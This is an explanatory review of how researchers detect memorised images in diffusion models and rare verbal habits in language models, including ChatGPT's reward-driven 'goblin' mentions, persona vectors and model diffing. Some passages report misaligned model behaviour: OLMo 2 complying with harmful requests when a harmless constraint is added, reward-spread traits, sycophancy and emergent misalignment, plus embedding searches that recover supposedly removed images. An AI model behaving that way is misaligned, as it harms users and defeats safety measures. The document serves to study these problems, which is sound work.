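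A text-to-image model can encode an attribute that prompts rarely bring out, so a low rate in the outputs is weak evidence that the model lacks the attribute. In *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models*, Aparicio Rodriguez, Miscouridou and Borovykh (2025) trained small diffusion models on pictures of coloured shapes and gradually removed examples of one concept. Prompts soon became unreliable at producing the concept, but adding a learned vector to the activations often still produced it, as long as the number of training examples was above a low threshold.

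RAIGen can miss such an attribute too, because its autoencoder learns only from images the model has generated. If an attribute appears in one image out of 10,000, there is a 61% chance that none of the 5,000 images shows it.

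## Neurons blamed for repeated training images in Stable Diffusion

RAIGen looks for attributes that appear in few of the images for a prompt. For some prompts, however, Stable Diffusion produces a near-copy of the same training image every time, whatever the random seed (the number that determines the starting noise). Researchers call this memorisation. It is an extreme case of over-generation, and researchers disagree about whether a few neurons are responsible for it.

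The size of the excess depends on what the model's output is compared with. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, mostly recovered images that appeared at least 100 times among Stable Diffusion's 160 million training images. An image with 100 copies is one in 1.6 million of the training images, so a prompt that always produces it does so at 1.6 million times that rate. But if every training image with that prompt as its caption is the same picture, the model matches the training data for that caption, and the ratio is 1. Ross, Kamkari and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Framework for Understanding Memorization in Generative Models*, similarly distinguish memorisation driven by overfitting from memorisation driven by the data distribution itself.

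An experiment without prompts makes the comparison simpler. López Amado, Fumero and Locatello (2026), in *From Modes to Memories*, trained a diffusion model on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs, and repeated 64 of them between 2 and 800 times each. If the repeats came on top of the other photographs, these 64 made up about 20% of the training set. Of 50,000 generated images, 16,605 were copies of one of them, or 33%, so

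R = 0.33 / 0.20 ≈ 1.6

and the model over-generated the repeated photographs even relative to its own training data. The exact ratio depends on how similar two images must be to count as copies.

### Counting copies

Nasr and colleagues took the captions of the 350,000 most-duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training data and generated 500 images from each. They flagged a prompt if at least 10 of its 500 images were nearly identical. To avoid matching images that merely shared a grey background, they divided each image into 16 tiles and compared the tiles that differed most. They then checked the flagged images against the training data. Among the 175 million generated images, they found 94 distinct pictures within a strict distance of a training image, and inspection by eye raised the total to 109.

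Later studies mostly use SSCD, a similarity score from a network trained to recognise copied images, and often count a score above 0.7 as a copy. They also use the same list of 500 captions known to trigger copying in Stable Diffusion 1. Some of these captions make the model reproduce a whole training image ("verbatim" memorisation), while others make it reproduce only a layout or an object and vary the rest ("template" memorisation). Kim and No (2026), in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, warn that the list is not entirely clean. Only 86 of the captions are labelled as an exact match with their own training image, and some of the 500 trigger copying only with certain seeds.

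### The size of the prompt's effect

Counting copies requires many finished images. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models*, found a signal that appears much earlier. It is the average size, over T steps, of the difference between the two noise predictions that guidance combines:

d = (1/T) · Σ ‖ε(prompt) − ε(no prompt)‖

For an ordinary prompt, the starting noise largely determines the layout and colours, and the prompt only adjusts them. A memorised prompt produces the same picture from any starting noise, so it has to change the prediction much more, which makes d large.

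Wen and colleagues tested the signal on the 500 captions and on 2,000 other prompts that they assumed were not memorised. The signal had an AUC of 0.960 after the first step of generating a single image, and it detected 76% of the memorised prompts while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. After ten steps, the AUC was 0.989 and the signal detected 94.4%. Comparing 16 finished images per prompt by SSCD took about 40 seconds, rather than two, and detected only 52.3%.

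In normal use, most alarms could still be false. If one prompt in 10,000 were memorised, then among a million prompts the ten-step signal would flag about 94 of the 100 memorised ones and about 10,000 ordinary ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more of the memorised prompts.

The signal also doesn't identify the image. When López Amado and colleagues retested it on a cleaned-up part of the list, it separated memorised pairs of image and caption from ordinary pairs almost perfectly (AUC 0.999). When they gave the memorised images each other's captions, it separated the correct pairs from the swapped ones poorly (AUC 0.606). This is unsurprising, because d depends on the caption and not on any particular training image. *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (2025) instead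 proposes a detector that needs no caption and looks for images whose internal representation is "spiky" rather than balanced.

### How NeMo selects neurons

In *Finding NeMo*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024) searched the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt enters Stable Diffusion's U-Net, for the neurons responsible for the copying. Each of these layers turns every token of the prompt into a key and a value. The layer compares each region of the image with the keys to determine how much weight to give each token, then passes the region a weighted mixture of the values. NeMo examines the neurons that compute the values in the first half and the middle of the U-Net, because blocking these had the strongest effect on copying.

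For each memorised prompt, NeMo

1. computes how unusual each neuron's activation a is, as z = (a − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the neuron's mean and standard deviation over ordinary prompts;
2. switches off all neurons with a z above 5 or below −5, and lowers this threshold in small steps, also adding the most active neurons in each layer, until the network's first-step predictions for different seeds are no longer unusually similar;
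3. switches the neurons back on, first a layer at a time and then one by one, and drops those that can be active without the similarity returning.

The values depend only on the text, so a given prompt produces the same activations in these neurons for every seed and denoising step. A high z therefore shows that the prompt is unusual, and only the switching in steps 2 and 3 connects the neuron to copying.

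The last step cut the median number of neurons per prompt from 26.5 to 4 for verbatim prompts and from 674.5 to 21 for template prompts. Two-thirds of the verbatim prompts were left with five or fewer neurons, including 28 with only one. About a third of the template prompts still had 50 or more.

For verbatim prompts, switching off the selected neurons reduced the median SSCD similarity to the training image from 0.83 to 0.09. Switching off equally many random neurons in the same layers left it at 0.80. The similarity between images from different seeds fell from 0.99 to 0.16, so the prompts produced varied images, which matched the text about as well as before. Image quality on ordinary captions hardly changed even with 750 neurons switched off. The results for template prompts are harder to judge, because their SSCD similarity to the training image was only 0.04 before any neurons were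 switched off.

As with the object units in GANs, the interventions show that the neurons help cause the output, but a picture traced to a single neuron isn't necessarily stored there. One neuron was involved in copying several pictures of people and another in copying several podcast covers, and together they accounted for 17% of the verbatim prompts. Each seems to pass on information about a kind of content. Hintersdorf and colleagues say that the selected neurons trigger the copying and that other parts of the U-Net carry it out.

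The short lists also depend partly on the order of the checks. Suppose that switching off either neuron A or neuron B would stop a copy, and that step 2 has switched off both. If NeMo turns A back on first, B is still off and the copying doesn't return, so NeMo removes A from the list. Turning B on as well brings the copying back, so NeMo keeps B. It would then report B as the only memorisation neuron, although switching off A alone would also have stopped the copying.

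### The same images from other inputs

*Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace that can be Located* (2024) also reports that memorisation is local. It examines the U-Net's feed-forward layers with Wanda, which ranks weights by combining their size with the activity they receive. It finds very similar sets of neurons for different groups of memorised prompts. Removing the highest-ranked weights also stops the copying.

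*Finding DoRI* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with NeMo, tested whether the images were really gone after pruning with NeMo or Wanda. The U-Net receives a prompt as a list of vectors, called a text embedding, and most possible embeddings don't correspond to any words. The researchers searched automatically for other embeddings that would make the pruned model produce the supposedly removed images. The table gives the share of memorised images that appeared at least once in ten attempts.

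| Model | Pruning | Original captions | Other embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | None | 98% | – |
| | NeMo | 20% | 99% |
| | Wanda | 0% | 72% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | None | 100% | – |
| | NeMo | 6% | 100% |
| | Wanda | 0% | 53% |

The search could succeed by putting the picture into the embedding, which would reveal nothing about the model. To test this, Kowalczuk and colleagues ran the same search on training images that the model had not memorised, and it reproduced none of them. A longer search can put an arbitrary image into the embedding, but it had to be more than ten times as long to do so reliably.

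The percentages don't measure how often users would see a copy. An image that appears in only 10% of outputs has a 65% chance of appearing at least once in ten outputs. More importantly, users type words, not the vectors that the search produces. NeMo does reduce the rate of copying from known captions. The search matters when developers want to claim that an image is no longer in a model whose weights they publish.

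Kowalczuk and colleagues go further and argue that memorisation isn't local. They ran 100 searches for embeddings that reproduce one image, each starting from a random point. All 100 succeeded, and the embeddings they found were widely scattered. This explains why stopping one caption from producing the image isn't enough, but it doesn't rule out local storage, because many inputs could lead to an image stored in a small part of the network.

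In the layers that NeMo examines, the activations from these 100 embeddings differed about as much as those from captions of 100 different images. Some of this difference is unavoidable because the value neurons compute a fixed linear function of the embedding, so scattered embeddings usually produce scattered activations. The results were similar across the rest of the U-Net, where this explanation is less complete.

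NeMo and Wanda selected different weights depending on which embedding triggered the image. The selections for different embeddings of one image overlapped about as much as those for different images. This is evidence against a separate set of weights for each image, but it doesn't rule out a region that many memorised images share. Removing 10% of the weights with Wanda, instead of 1%, eliminated the copying but badly damaged the model's other images.

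Their alternative is to retrain the whole model. They repeatedly search for embeddings that reproduce a memorised image, then train the model to respond to those embeddings with similar but not identical pictures. They also train it on ordinary captioned images to preserve quality. After five rounds, a new search recovered 2% of the memorised images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 6% from version 2.0. For version 1.4, the FID improved slightly, from 14.44 to 13.61. Although retraining all the weights succeeded, this doesn't show that all of them held the images. The final test also used the same kind of search as the training, so other searches might recover more.

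### Other places to interrupt the copying

Two studies from 2026 attribute the copying to other parts of the system. Kim and No examined the text encoder, which pads short prompts to 77 tokens by repeating the marker for the end of the text. The encoder learned in training to summarise the whole prompt at this marker, so the padding contains dozens of near-copies of the summary. When Kim and No blanked the embeddings of the actual words in memorised prompts, the images still had an SSCD similarity of 0.42 to the model's normal output. Blanking the padding instead reduced the similarity to 0.07. Padding with exclamation marks and blanking the one remaining end marker gave 0.08 with little loss of quality, so this method can stop copying from known captions without changing any neuron in the U-Net.

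They also point out that Stable Diffusion 2.1 doesn't pad with the end marker and rarely copies images exactly. This comparison is weaker evidence, because the developers had also removed duplicates from the training data.

Lian, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads*, return to the view that a small part of the U-Net is responsible for memorisation. Each cross-attention layer has several heads, which weight the prompt's tokens independently. Lian and colleagues measured how much each head's weights differ between runs with and without the prompt. For memorised prompts, a few heads showed unusually large differences, mainly in the first four of the 16 layers. Reducing the output of the three heads with the largest differences in a layer made the generated image much less similar to the training image, while reducing the three with the smallest differences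 had almost no effect.

The full method removes only the part of a head's output that the prompt adds. The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 1.4, with three heads per layer. The last column measures how well the image matches the prompt, so higher is better.

| Layers changed | Similarity to training image | Match with prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.512 | 0.301 |
| 1–4 | 0.158 | 0.259 |
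| 5–8 | 0.426 | 0.269 |
| 9–12 | 0.441 | 0.293 |
| 13–16 | 0.396 | 0.297 |
| 5–16 | 0.218 | 0.193 |

The early layers are clearly the best place to intervene. Changing only the other twelve layers also removed more than half of the similarity, but the images matched the prompt much less well. The main tests used known captions, so they don't address the objection from *Finding DoRI*. The method might resist other embeddings better than NeMo because it selects heads for each input instead of removing a fixed set, but this also means the heads aren't one fixed location for an image.

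These findings are compatible unless each is taken to show where the model stores the image. Copying from a caption requires the text encoder to summarise the caption, the attention heads to select from that summary, the value neurons to pass on the selected information and later layers to generate the image. Breaking any of these steps can stop the copy. If intervening on a unit stops an output for the tested prompts, this therefore shows that the unit is part of a route from those prompts to the output. Other prompts may produce the output without that unit, and the tendency to produce it may also lie elsewhere in the network.

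### Images retained but not generated

López Amado and colleagues propose a test for whether a model retains an image. The test doesn't depend on finding a prompt for the image. They give the image to the network, set it to remove noise of a fixed strength, feed the result back in, and repeat this up to 50 times. A retained image stays nearly the same, while others move away from the original. The critical scale is the highest noise strength at which the image stays nearly the same.

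In the model trained on repeated photographs, the median critical scale was 0.14 for photographs that appeared once, and between 1.04 and 1.43 for groups that appeared 8 to 800 times. The test perfectly separated the repeated photographs from those that appeared once. However, increasing the number of copies from 8 to 800 raised the critical scale by a factor of only 1.38, so the critical scale is a poor measure of how often a photograph appears in the training data.

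The critical scale can also be high for an image that the model doesn't generate. In another experiment, López Amado and colleagues added pictures from several sources to 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, each between 1 and 32 times, and drew 100,000 samples from the trained model. Pictures added fewer than about eight times never appeared in the samples. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test still flagged many of the added pictures that never appeared, including 88% of the coloured handwritten digits, which are very unlike the photographs, and 26% of the CIFAR-10 photographs. A picture added four times made up about one in 2,900 training images, so the samples would have included about 35 copies if the model had generated it at the same rate. The model had retained many such pictures but generated them far less often than they occurred in its training data.

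## ChatGPT's goblins and activation directions for style and character

A memorised caption makes Stable Diffusion produce the same picture almost every time. A language model's verbal habits are harder to notice because they appear in only a small share of its replies, across many unrelated prompts. From late 2025, several versions of ChatGPT mentioned goblins and gremlins unusually often, mostly in metaphors. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) quotes a reply that called ovens "filthy little goblins". OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward used in training.

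The published investigation compared outputs, rewards and training data, but doesn't report reading activations. Reading them might have helped explain ChatGPT's overuse of the word "goblin", but probably wouldn't have revealed it.

### The goblin investigation

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become too familiar. OpenAI began checking for specific verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them. Use of "goblin" had risen 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" had risen 52%. Relative to the rates before the launch, the over-generation ratios are 2.75 and 1.52. OpenAI doesn't give the rates themselves, so the ratios don't show how often users saw the words.

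Mentions rose again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found where they were concentrated. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the one called Nerdy had a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation) asking for playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all goblin mentions, so it was over-represented by a factor of

0.667 / 0.025 ≈ 27

The other personalities produced 33.3% of the mentions in 97.5% of the responses, a factor of 0.34. An average Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions of goblins as an average response from the rest. These factors measure how the mentions were distributed across personalities. They would be the same if every personality had used the word a tenth as often, so they can't show whether there were too many mentions in total.

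OpenAI next examined reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model generates responses, a reward scores them, and the high-scoring ones become more likely. It used Codex, its coding agent, to help compare responses to the same task with and without the creature words. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the responses with these words in 76.2% of the datasets. If the scores were unrelated to the words, this would be expected in about half of the datasets. Even with 21 datasets, the smallest number that gives 76.2%, chance alone would produce a percentage at least this high only about 1.3% of the time. The percentage doesn't show how much higher the scores were.

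The reward applied only to responses with the Nerdy prompt, but during training, mentions of goblins without that prompt rose by nearly the same relative proportion. OpenAI describes a feedback loop that could spread the habit further. Some of the playful responses that earn high rewards contain goblins, so the model mentions goblins more often. Some of its responses then become examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given text, and this makes goblins even more common. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with goblins and gremlins. Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were found to be similar habits, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

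The evidence for the loop is weaker than the evidence for the reward. OpenAI found the words in the fine-tuning data, but it doesn't describe comparing a model trained on those examples with one trained without them.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. Retiring Nerdy could eliminate only about two-thirds of the mentions, because the rest came from responses that didn't use that personality. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did. For Codex, OpenAI added an instruction not to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction in full.

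A small test can easily miss a habit like this. The forum post *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* describes about an hour of experiments done before OpenAI published its explanation. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins in none of ten replies when asked what it would want to discuss about fantasy and adventure. Even if those replies had been typical of normal use, zero out of ten is compatible with a true rate of up to about 26%. The post took the scarcity of goblins as evidence against a cause in training, but that conclusion turned out to be wrong.

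### Persona vectors

Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025, are directions in a language model's activation space that correspond to traits such as flattery or a tendency to invent facts. To find one, researchers instruct the model to show the trait in one set of replies and to avoid it in another. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, give the formula as

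v = (average of h over replies with the trait) − (average of h over replies without it)

where h is the residual stream at a chosen layer, averaged over the tokens of a reply. Adding a multiple of v during generation strengthens the trait. To monitor the trait instead, researchers project a reply's activations onto the direction:

m = h · v / ‖v‖

A high m means that the activations resemble those of replies with the trait. *Neural Transparency* (2025) tested such scores with system prompts that specified a trait at five levels, and the scores rose linearly with the level. The projection can therefore measure how strongly a prompt calls for a trait.

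Measuring how often a trait appears takes another step. Suppose that replies with the trait have an average projection of m₁ and replies without it m₀. If a share p of all replies has the trait, the overall average is p · m₁ + (1 − p) · m₀, so

p = (overall average − m₀) / (m₁ − m₀)

With m₁ = 10, m₀ = 2 and an overall average of 4, p is 25%. But m₁ comes from replies written under instructions to show the trait, and the trait may be milder in normal use. If ordinary replies with the trait average only 6, p is 50%. Finding the right m₁ requires labelled ordinary replies, which could also be used to count the trait directly.

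This calculation would work badly for goblins. If the share of replies with a goblin rises from 1 in 1,000 to 2.75 in 1,000, the overall average rises by only 0.00175 × 8 = 0.014, and a slight change in the tone of all replies could easily hide that increase. Averaging over tokens weakens the signal further. In a 500-token reply, shifting one token's activations by 10 raises the reply's average by only 0.02. A vector for playful language would be easier to measure, but a reply can be playful without mentioning goblins.

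Zeng and colleagues found another limitation when they tested 53 traits on two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. A language model scored each trait from 0 to 100 in replies with and without steering. All nine traits related to carrying out tasks, such as resourcefulness, were already strong without steering, and the strongest steering raised them by an average of only 3.8 points in Qwen3-8B and 2.4 in gpt-oss-20b. General traits, such as sarcasm and exaggeration, rose by an average of 21.4 points in Qwen3-8B and 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b. A trait that already scores 95 has little room to rise, so looking for the largest steering effects would tend to miss the traits a model shows most. The scores without steering reveal those traits, but they are based on the replies rather than the model's activations.

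### Predicting and tracking changes during training

Researchers can also project a fine-tuning dataset onto a persona vector before training on it. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) reports that the original work on persona vectors found strong correlations between these projections and later changes in behaviour. Such a check might have shown that ChatGPT's fine-tuning data would make it more playful. It could also catch what a word filter misses, since deleting every "goblin" from a dataset may leave some of the style behind. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), for example, one model generated number sequences under a prompt that gave it a trait, and a second model was trained on those sequences. Although the data contained only numbers, the second model's activations moved in nearly the same direction as the prompt had moved the first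 model's.

A reading can correlate with later behaviour without being specific to the trait. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that readings taken before fine-tuning correlated at 0.79–0.80 with how far the model's answers later shifted. But the readings for one training task predicted the shifts from another nearly as well. The readings mostly reflected how easily the answer to each prompt could change.

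Traits also drift when nothing in the data favours them. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) measured the probability that a model would name particular animals during training on data with no intended preference. Some probabilities rose and others fell, and those that started higher fluctuated more (correlations of 0.83 and 0.87 in two settings). A rise in a trait is therefore evidence about the training data only if it exceeds the drift in a control run.

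*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) takes its trait directions from the model before fine-tuning and projects the average activations of each later checkpoint (a saved version of the model) onto them. Training could change how the model represents a trait, so that the old direction no longer matches that representation.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, avoid this risk by leaving the layers they read unchanged. They study how reinforcement learning can spread a trait that the reward doesn't target, and they use an equation from evolutionary biology, the Price equation. Let s be a reply's score for the trait, T the average score over all replies, and ω the factor by which a training step changes the reply's probability. Then

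change in T = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω · Δs]

The covariance is positive when training makes replies with the trait more likely. The second term measures changes in the score of the same reply. It is zero for a property of the text, because a reply that contains "goblin" contains it whichever version of the model wrote it. If s is 1 for replies with a goblin and 0 for the others, T is the share p. Suppose p is 1% and a training step makes goblin replies 1.5 times as likely. The covariance is 0.01 × 1.5 − 0.01 = 0.005, so the share rises to 1.5%.

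Soubki and colleagues trained a small model on arithmetic questions with four possible answers and a hint from the user. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When the training hints were right at least half of the time, the model later followed almost every wrong hint in the test. When they were right 25% of the time (the same as guessing) or less, it ignored them. The reward made following the user more common because it often led to the right answer, much as goblins spread because they appeared in responses that scored well for playfulness.

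They also tracked 15 sparse autoencoder features while another model trained on word problems. The predicted changes from one training step to the next had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured ones. The Price equation is an identity, so this result mainly shows that their samples were large enough to estimate both sides. The equation can explain a change only after it happens, because it needs the new probabilities.

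This approach comes close to detecting over-generation from activations, because it averages a feature over ordinary outputs and uses the previous checkpoint as the reference. The features don't need names, because the researchers chose most of them for their correlation with the reward. However, a higher average can mean that a feature activates more strongly rather than in more replies. The researchers also kept only features active in at least 10% of samples, so a feature for goblins would probably not have qualified.

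### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Comparing a model's activations before and after fine-tuning can reveal what the fine-tuning was about, even on unrelated text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran both versions of a model on 10,000 samples of ordinary text and averaged the difference at each of the first five tokens:

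δⱼ = average of (h after fine-tuning − h before fine-tuning) at token j

They read δ in two ways. The first method inserts it into a prompt that makes the model name the words most closely associated with it. The second adds it to the activations while the model writes. For a model that had learned false facts about baking cakes, the first method produced words such as "culinary", and the second made the model answer a request for a joke with a text about baking.

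The researchers tested 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts, six had learned from harmful advice, six played a game with a secret word, and one had come to prefer cats after training on number sequences. An agent based on GPT-5 tried to work out what each model's fine-tuning had been about. With the activation results and five prompts to the models, it identified the general subject in 91% of cases. Without the activation results, it did so in only 39%, even with 50 prompts. It got most of the details right in 30% of cases with the activation results and 1% without them.

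Minder and colleagues warn that these traces are probably much stronger than those of normal training. If every training example is about cakes, a model can improve its predictions by adding a constant shift towards cakes everywhere. Cancelling the shift made the models worse at predicting the fine-tuning data and made two of the three tested better at predicting ordinary text, as one would expect from overfitting. Mixing in one unrelated text for every ten training examples weakened the traces considerably, and with equal amounts the agent could no longer reliably identify the subject. Broad fine-tuning like that used to turn a model into a chatbot left little or no trace. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) finds that how well activations reveal a planted quirk depends strongly on the training method.

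ChatGPT's training resembles the broad case, because it covers many kinds of task and only some of the examples contain goblins. The averaged difference on the first few tokens of random text would probably not have revealed them. Even a clear trace wouldn't have shown that ChatGPT mentioned goblins too often. Many of the 33 models had strong traces of a subject that didn't appear in their replies to 50 prompts, so the strength of a trace is a poor guide to how often the subject appears in replies.

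A related method, *Diff Mining* (2026), uses the models' output probabilities instead of their activations. It compares the scores that two versions of a model give to possible next tokens and lists the tokens that fine-tuning amplified. This is a more direct way to look for a word habit, and it should reveal "goblin" if the comparison texts include places where the model might say it.

### Unplanned habits in OLMo 2

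The researchers in these experiments knew which habits to look for because the habits had been planted. Xiao and Aranguri instead looked for unplanned habits in the real training of OLMo 2, an open language model whose developers also published the training data. They studied direct preference optimisation (DPO), a training stage in which the model learns from 378,341 pairs of responses to prefer the accepted response over the rejected one.

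They represented each change in behaviour, and each training pair, by a difference of average activations:

behaviour vector = h(new model's reply) − h(old model's reply)

data vector = h(accepted response) − h(rejected response)

All four activations come from the old model, which only reads the text, so the vectors are comparable. A high cosine similarity between the two vectors suggests that the training pair pushed the model towards the new reply. Xiao and Aranguri calculated the similarities for a random sample of 350 user prompts and 350 training pairs, grouped those with similar patterns, and read the groups.

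One group showed that the new model had started to put titles in bold, and another showed that it gave longer replies to greetings such as "Hi". A third showed that the model sometimes complied with harmful requests if the user added a harmless instruction, such as a word limit. The researchers hadn't specified any of these behaviors beforehand.

To study the third habit further, they built a vector from 150 examples and ranked all the training pairs by similarity to it. They then removed the highest-ranked pairs, or switched which response counted as accepted, and trained the model again. The table shows the percentage of harmful replies to 120 test prompts, which was 7.63% with the original data.

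| How they chose the pairs | 3,000 removed | 30,000 removed | 30,000 switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 6.78 | 6.67 | 4.96 |
| Gradients | 3.75 | 5.78 | 2.51 |
| Ratings by a language model | 3.48 | 3.61 | 3.73 |
| Activations | 5.13 | 2.86 | 1.66 |

Activations gave the best results when 30,000 pairs were removed, but the other two methods did better when only 3,000 were. The differences are also less certain than they look, because the published error margins cover the choice of test prompts but not the variation between training runs, and removing 12,000 random pairs raised the rate to 8.18%. Even so, the retraining is much stronger evidence of a cause than finding suspicious examples in the data, which is what OpenAI did for the feedback loop.

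This search for unknown habits would probably have missed the goblins, because if they appear in one reply in 1,000, a sample of 350 replies has a 70% chance of containing no mention of them. The groups show which changes resemble one another, but researchers still have to count outputs to find out how common each change is. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) similarly recommends using crosscoders, which learn one dictionary of features for two models, to suggest differences that nobody had thought of, and other methods to confirm them. Barez and colleagues add that it is hard to tell whether a feature of a fine-tuned model comes from the fine-tuning.

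Once someone has noticed the goblins, searching the training data for the word "goblin" is simpler than ranking the data by activations. Xiao and Aranguri chose to study harmful compliance partly because no single word identifies it. Activations might therefore have been more useful for the overfamiliar tone that users first complained about than for the goblins. But searches that use only outputs can also work for habits that no single word identifies. The tool in *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) takes a description of a failure, such as misjudging a user's emotions, and looks for prompts that trigger it. It found unintended behaviours in leading models without access to their activations.

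### Features behind a behaviour

OpenAI did have a method for connecting a behaviour to internal features. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, published it about five months before the goblin report. Earlier, OpenAI researchers had selected the features whose activity differed most between a well-behaved model and a badly behaved one. But the features that differ most need not cause the behaviour, so Dupre la Tour and Mossing compare pairs of replies to the same prompt from a single model, one with the behaviour and one without. For each reply, a feature's attribution is

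attribution = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here a is the activation vector at a token of the prompt, ā is its average over many prompts, d is the feature's direction, and g is the gradient of the reply's loss, which falls as the reply becomes more likely. The score is high when the feature is unusually active and its activity makes that reply more likely. The researchers subtract the score for the reply without the behaviour from the score for the reply with it, then average over all pairs. They then steer with the 100 highest-scoring features to check their effect.

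They tried this on a model that gave false health information and behaved badly in other ways, and on one that endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have. For both models, choosing features by attribution found more that changed the behaviour than choosing them by differences in activity. The same feature, associated with outrage and provocative language, came first in both cases.

The method would have suited the goblin investigation, because OpenAI had already collected responses to the same task with and without creature words. It might have shown whether goblins, pigeons and an overfamiliar tone depend on one feature for playfulness or on several. It wouldn't have shown how common these traits were, because each pair contains one reply with creature words and one without. The result could be the same whether the model mentions goblins in half of its replies or in one of 10,000.

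### Detectors that fail on new data

A detector trained on activations may learn something that merely accompanies the property. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) found this problem in detectors of hallucinations, which are statements that a model makes up or that contradict its source text. Much of the testing used RAGTruth, a dataset of human-labelled model responses to three tasks. For the language model LLaMA-2 7B, 86% of the responses that describe a business from structured data contain hallucinations, compared with 52% of answers to questions and 46% of summaries.

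A rule that labels only business descriptions, and all of them, as hallucinations has an AUC of 0.71, compared with 0.73 for ReDeEP, a leading detector. Within the separate tasks, where recognising the task doesn't help, ReDeEP's AUC was 0.40, 0.64 and 0.58. A simple classifier could also tell from the activations, without error, whether a prompt came from the business task.

The researchers then applied detectors developed on RAGTruth to answers about Wikipedia passages from another dataset, SQuAD. The table gives the AUC for LLaMA-2 7B, where 0.5 is chance.

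| Detector | RAGTruth | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| ReDeEP | 0.732 | 0.516 |
| SAPLMA, an earlier detector | 0.749 | 0.552 |
| Linear classifier | 0.795 | 0.514 |
| Random forest | 0.699 | 0.503 |
| Classifier on sparse autoencoder features | 0.711 | 0.485 |

People labelled the RAGTruth responses, while a language model labelled those for SQuAD, so different labelling standards may explain part of the drop. Dubanowska and colleagues suggest looking for narrower, clearly defined kinds of hallucination, though they don't claim that a general detector is impossible.

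A mention of a goblin is much better defined than a hallucination, and a detector for it should be easier to build. But it could fall into the same trap. Suppose that a detector recognises only the Nerdy system prompt and labels every Nerdy response as containing a goblin. If each mention is in a separate response, it would catch 66.7% of the responses with goblins and correctly pass about 97.5% of the others, for an AUC of

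(0.667 + 0.975) / 2 ≈ 0.82

without having learned anything about goblins. On GPT-5.5, which never had the Nerdy personality, it would find none, even though the word had become more common. Comparing responses to the same task under the same system prompt, as OpenAI did with its rewards, would remove this shortcut. The detector would still need a test on a new model version, with enough labelled responses to measure its errors there.

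## Estimating how often a language model produces a rare output

If a model mentions goblins in one reply out of 10,000, getting a usable estimate of that rate takes tens of thousands of replies, even with a perfect detector. Some researchers have tried to avoid this by computing the probability of an output from the network's activations or weights. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) set up the task that most later work builds on. Wu and Hilton worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that wants to measure dangerous behaviour too rare to show up in tests. Their experiments used harmless tokens, whose true rates they could check.

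### The task and plain sampling

The models in these experiments always write the token with the highest logit, which is the score a model gives each possible next token. The sampler therefore adds no randomness, and all of it comes from the input. A program draws the tokens of an input independently from known distributions, and the quantity to estimate is

p = probability, over random inputs, that token t has the highest logit

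Wu and Hilton used transformers with one, two and four layers, a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens and eight input distributions, including hexadecimal characters and Spanish words. To measure how often each token was the output, they ran the models on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each distribution. They picked 256 tokens with rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000. The lowest measured rates are uncertain, because a token with a rate of one in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, which gives a standard error of 48% of the rate.

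Each method could run the model only 2¹⁶ = 65,536 times. For a token with a rate of one in a million, the expected number of hits is 0.066, and the chance of getting none is

(1 − 10⁻⁶)^65,536 ≈ 0.94

So plain sampling gives an estimate of zero 94% of the time. The other 6% of the time, the estimate is at least 1/65,536, which is 15 times the true probability. Reducing the standard error to 10% of the true probability takes about 100 hits, or 100 million runs.

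### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws inputs that make the token more likely, then corrects for having done so. Let P(x) be the probability of input x under the original distribution and S(x) its probability under the altered one. The estimate from n altered inputs is

p̂ = (1/n) · Σ P(x)/S(x)

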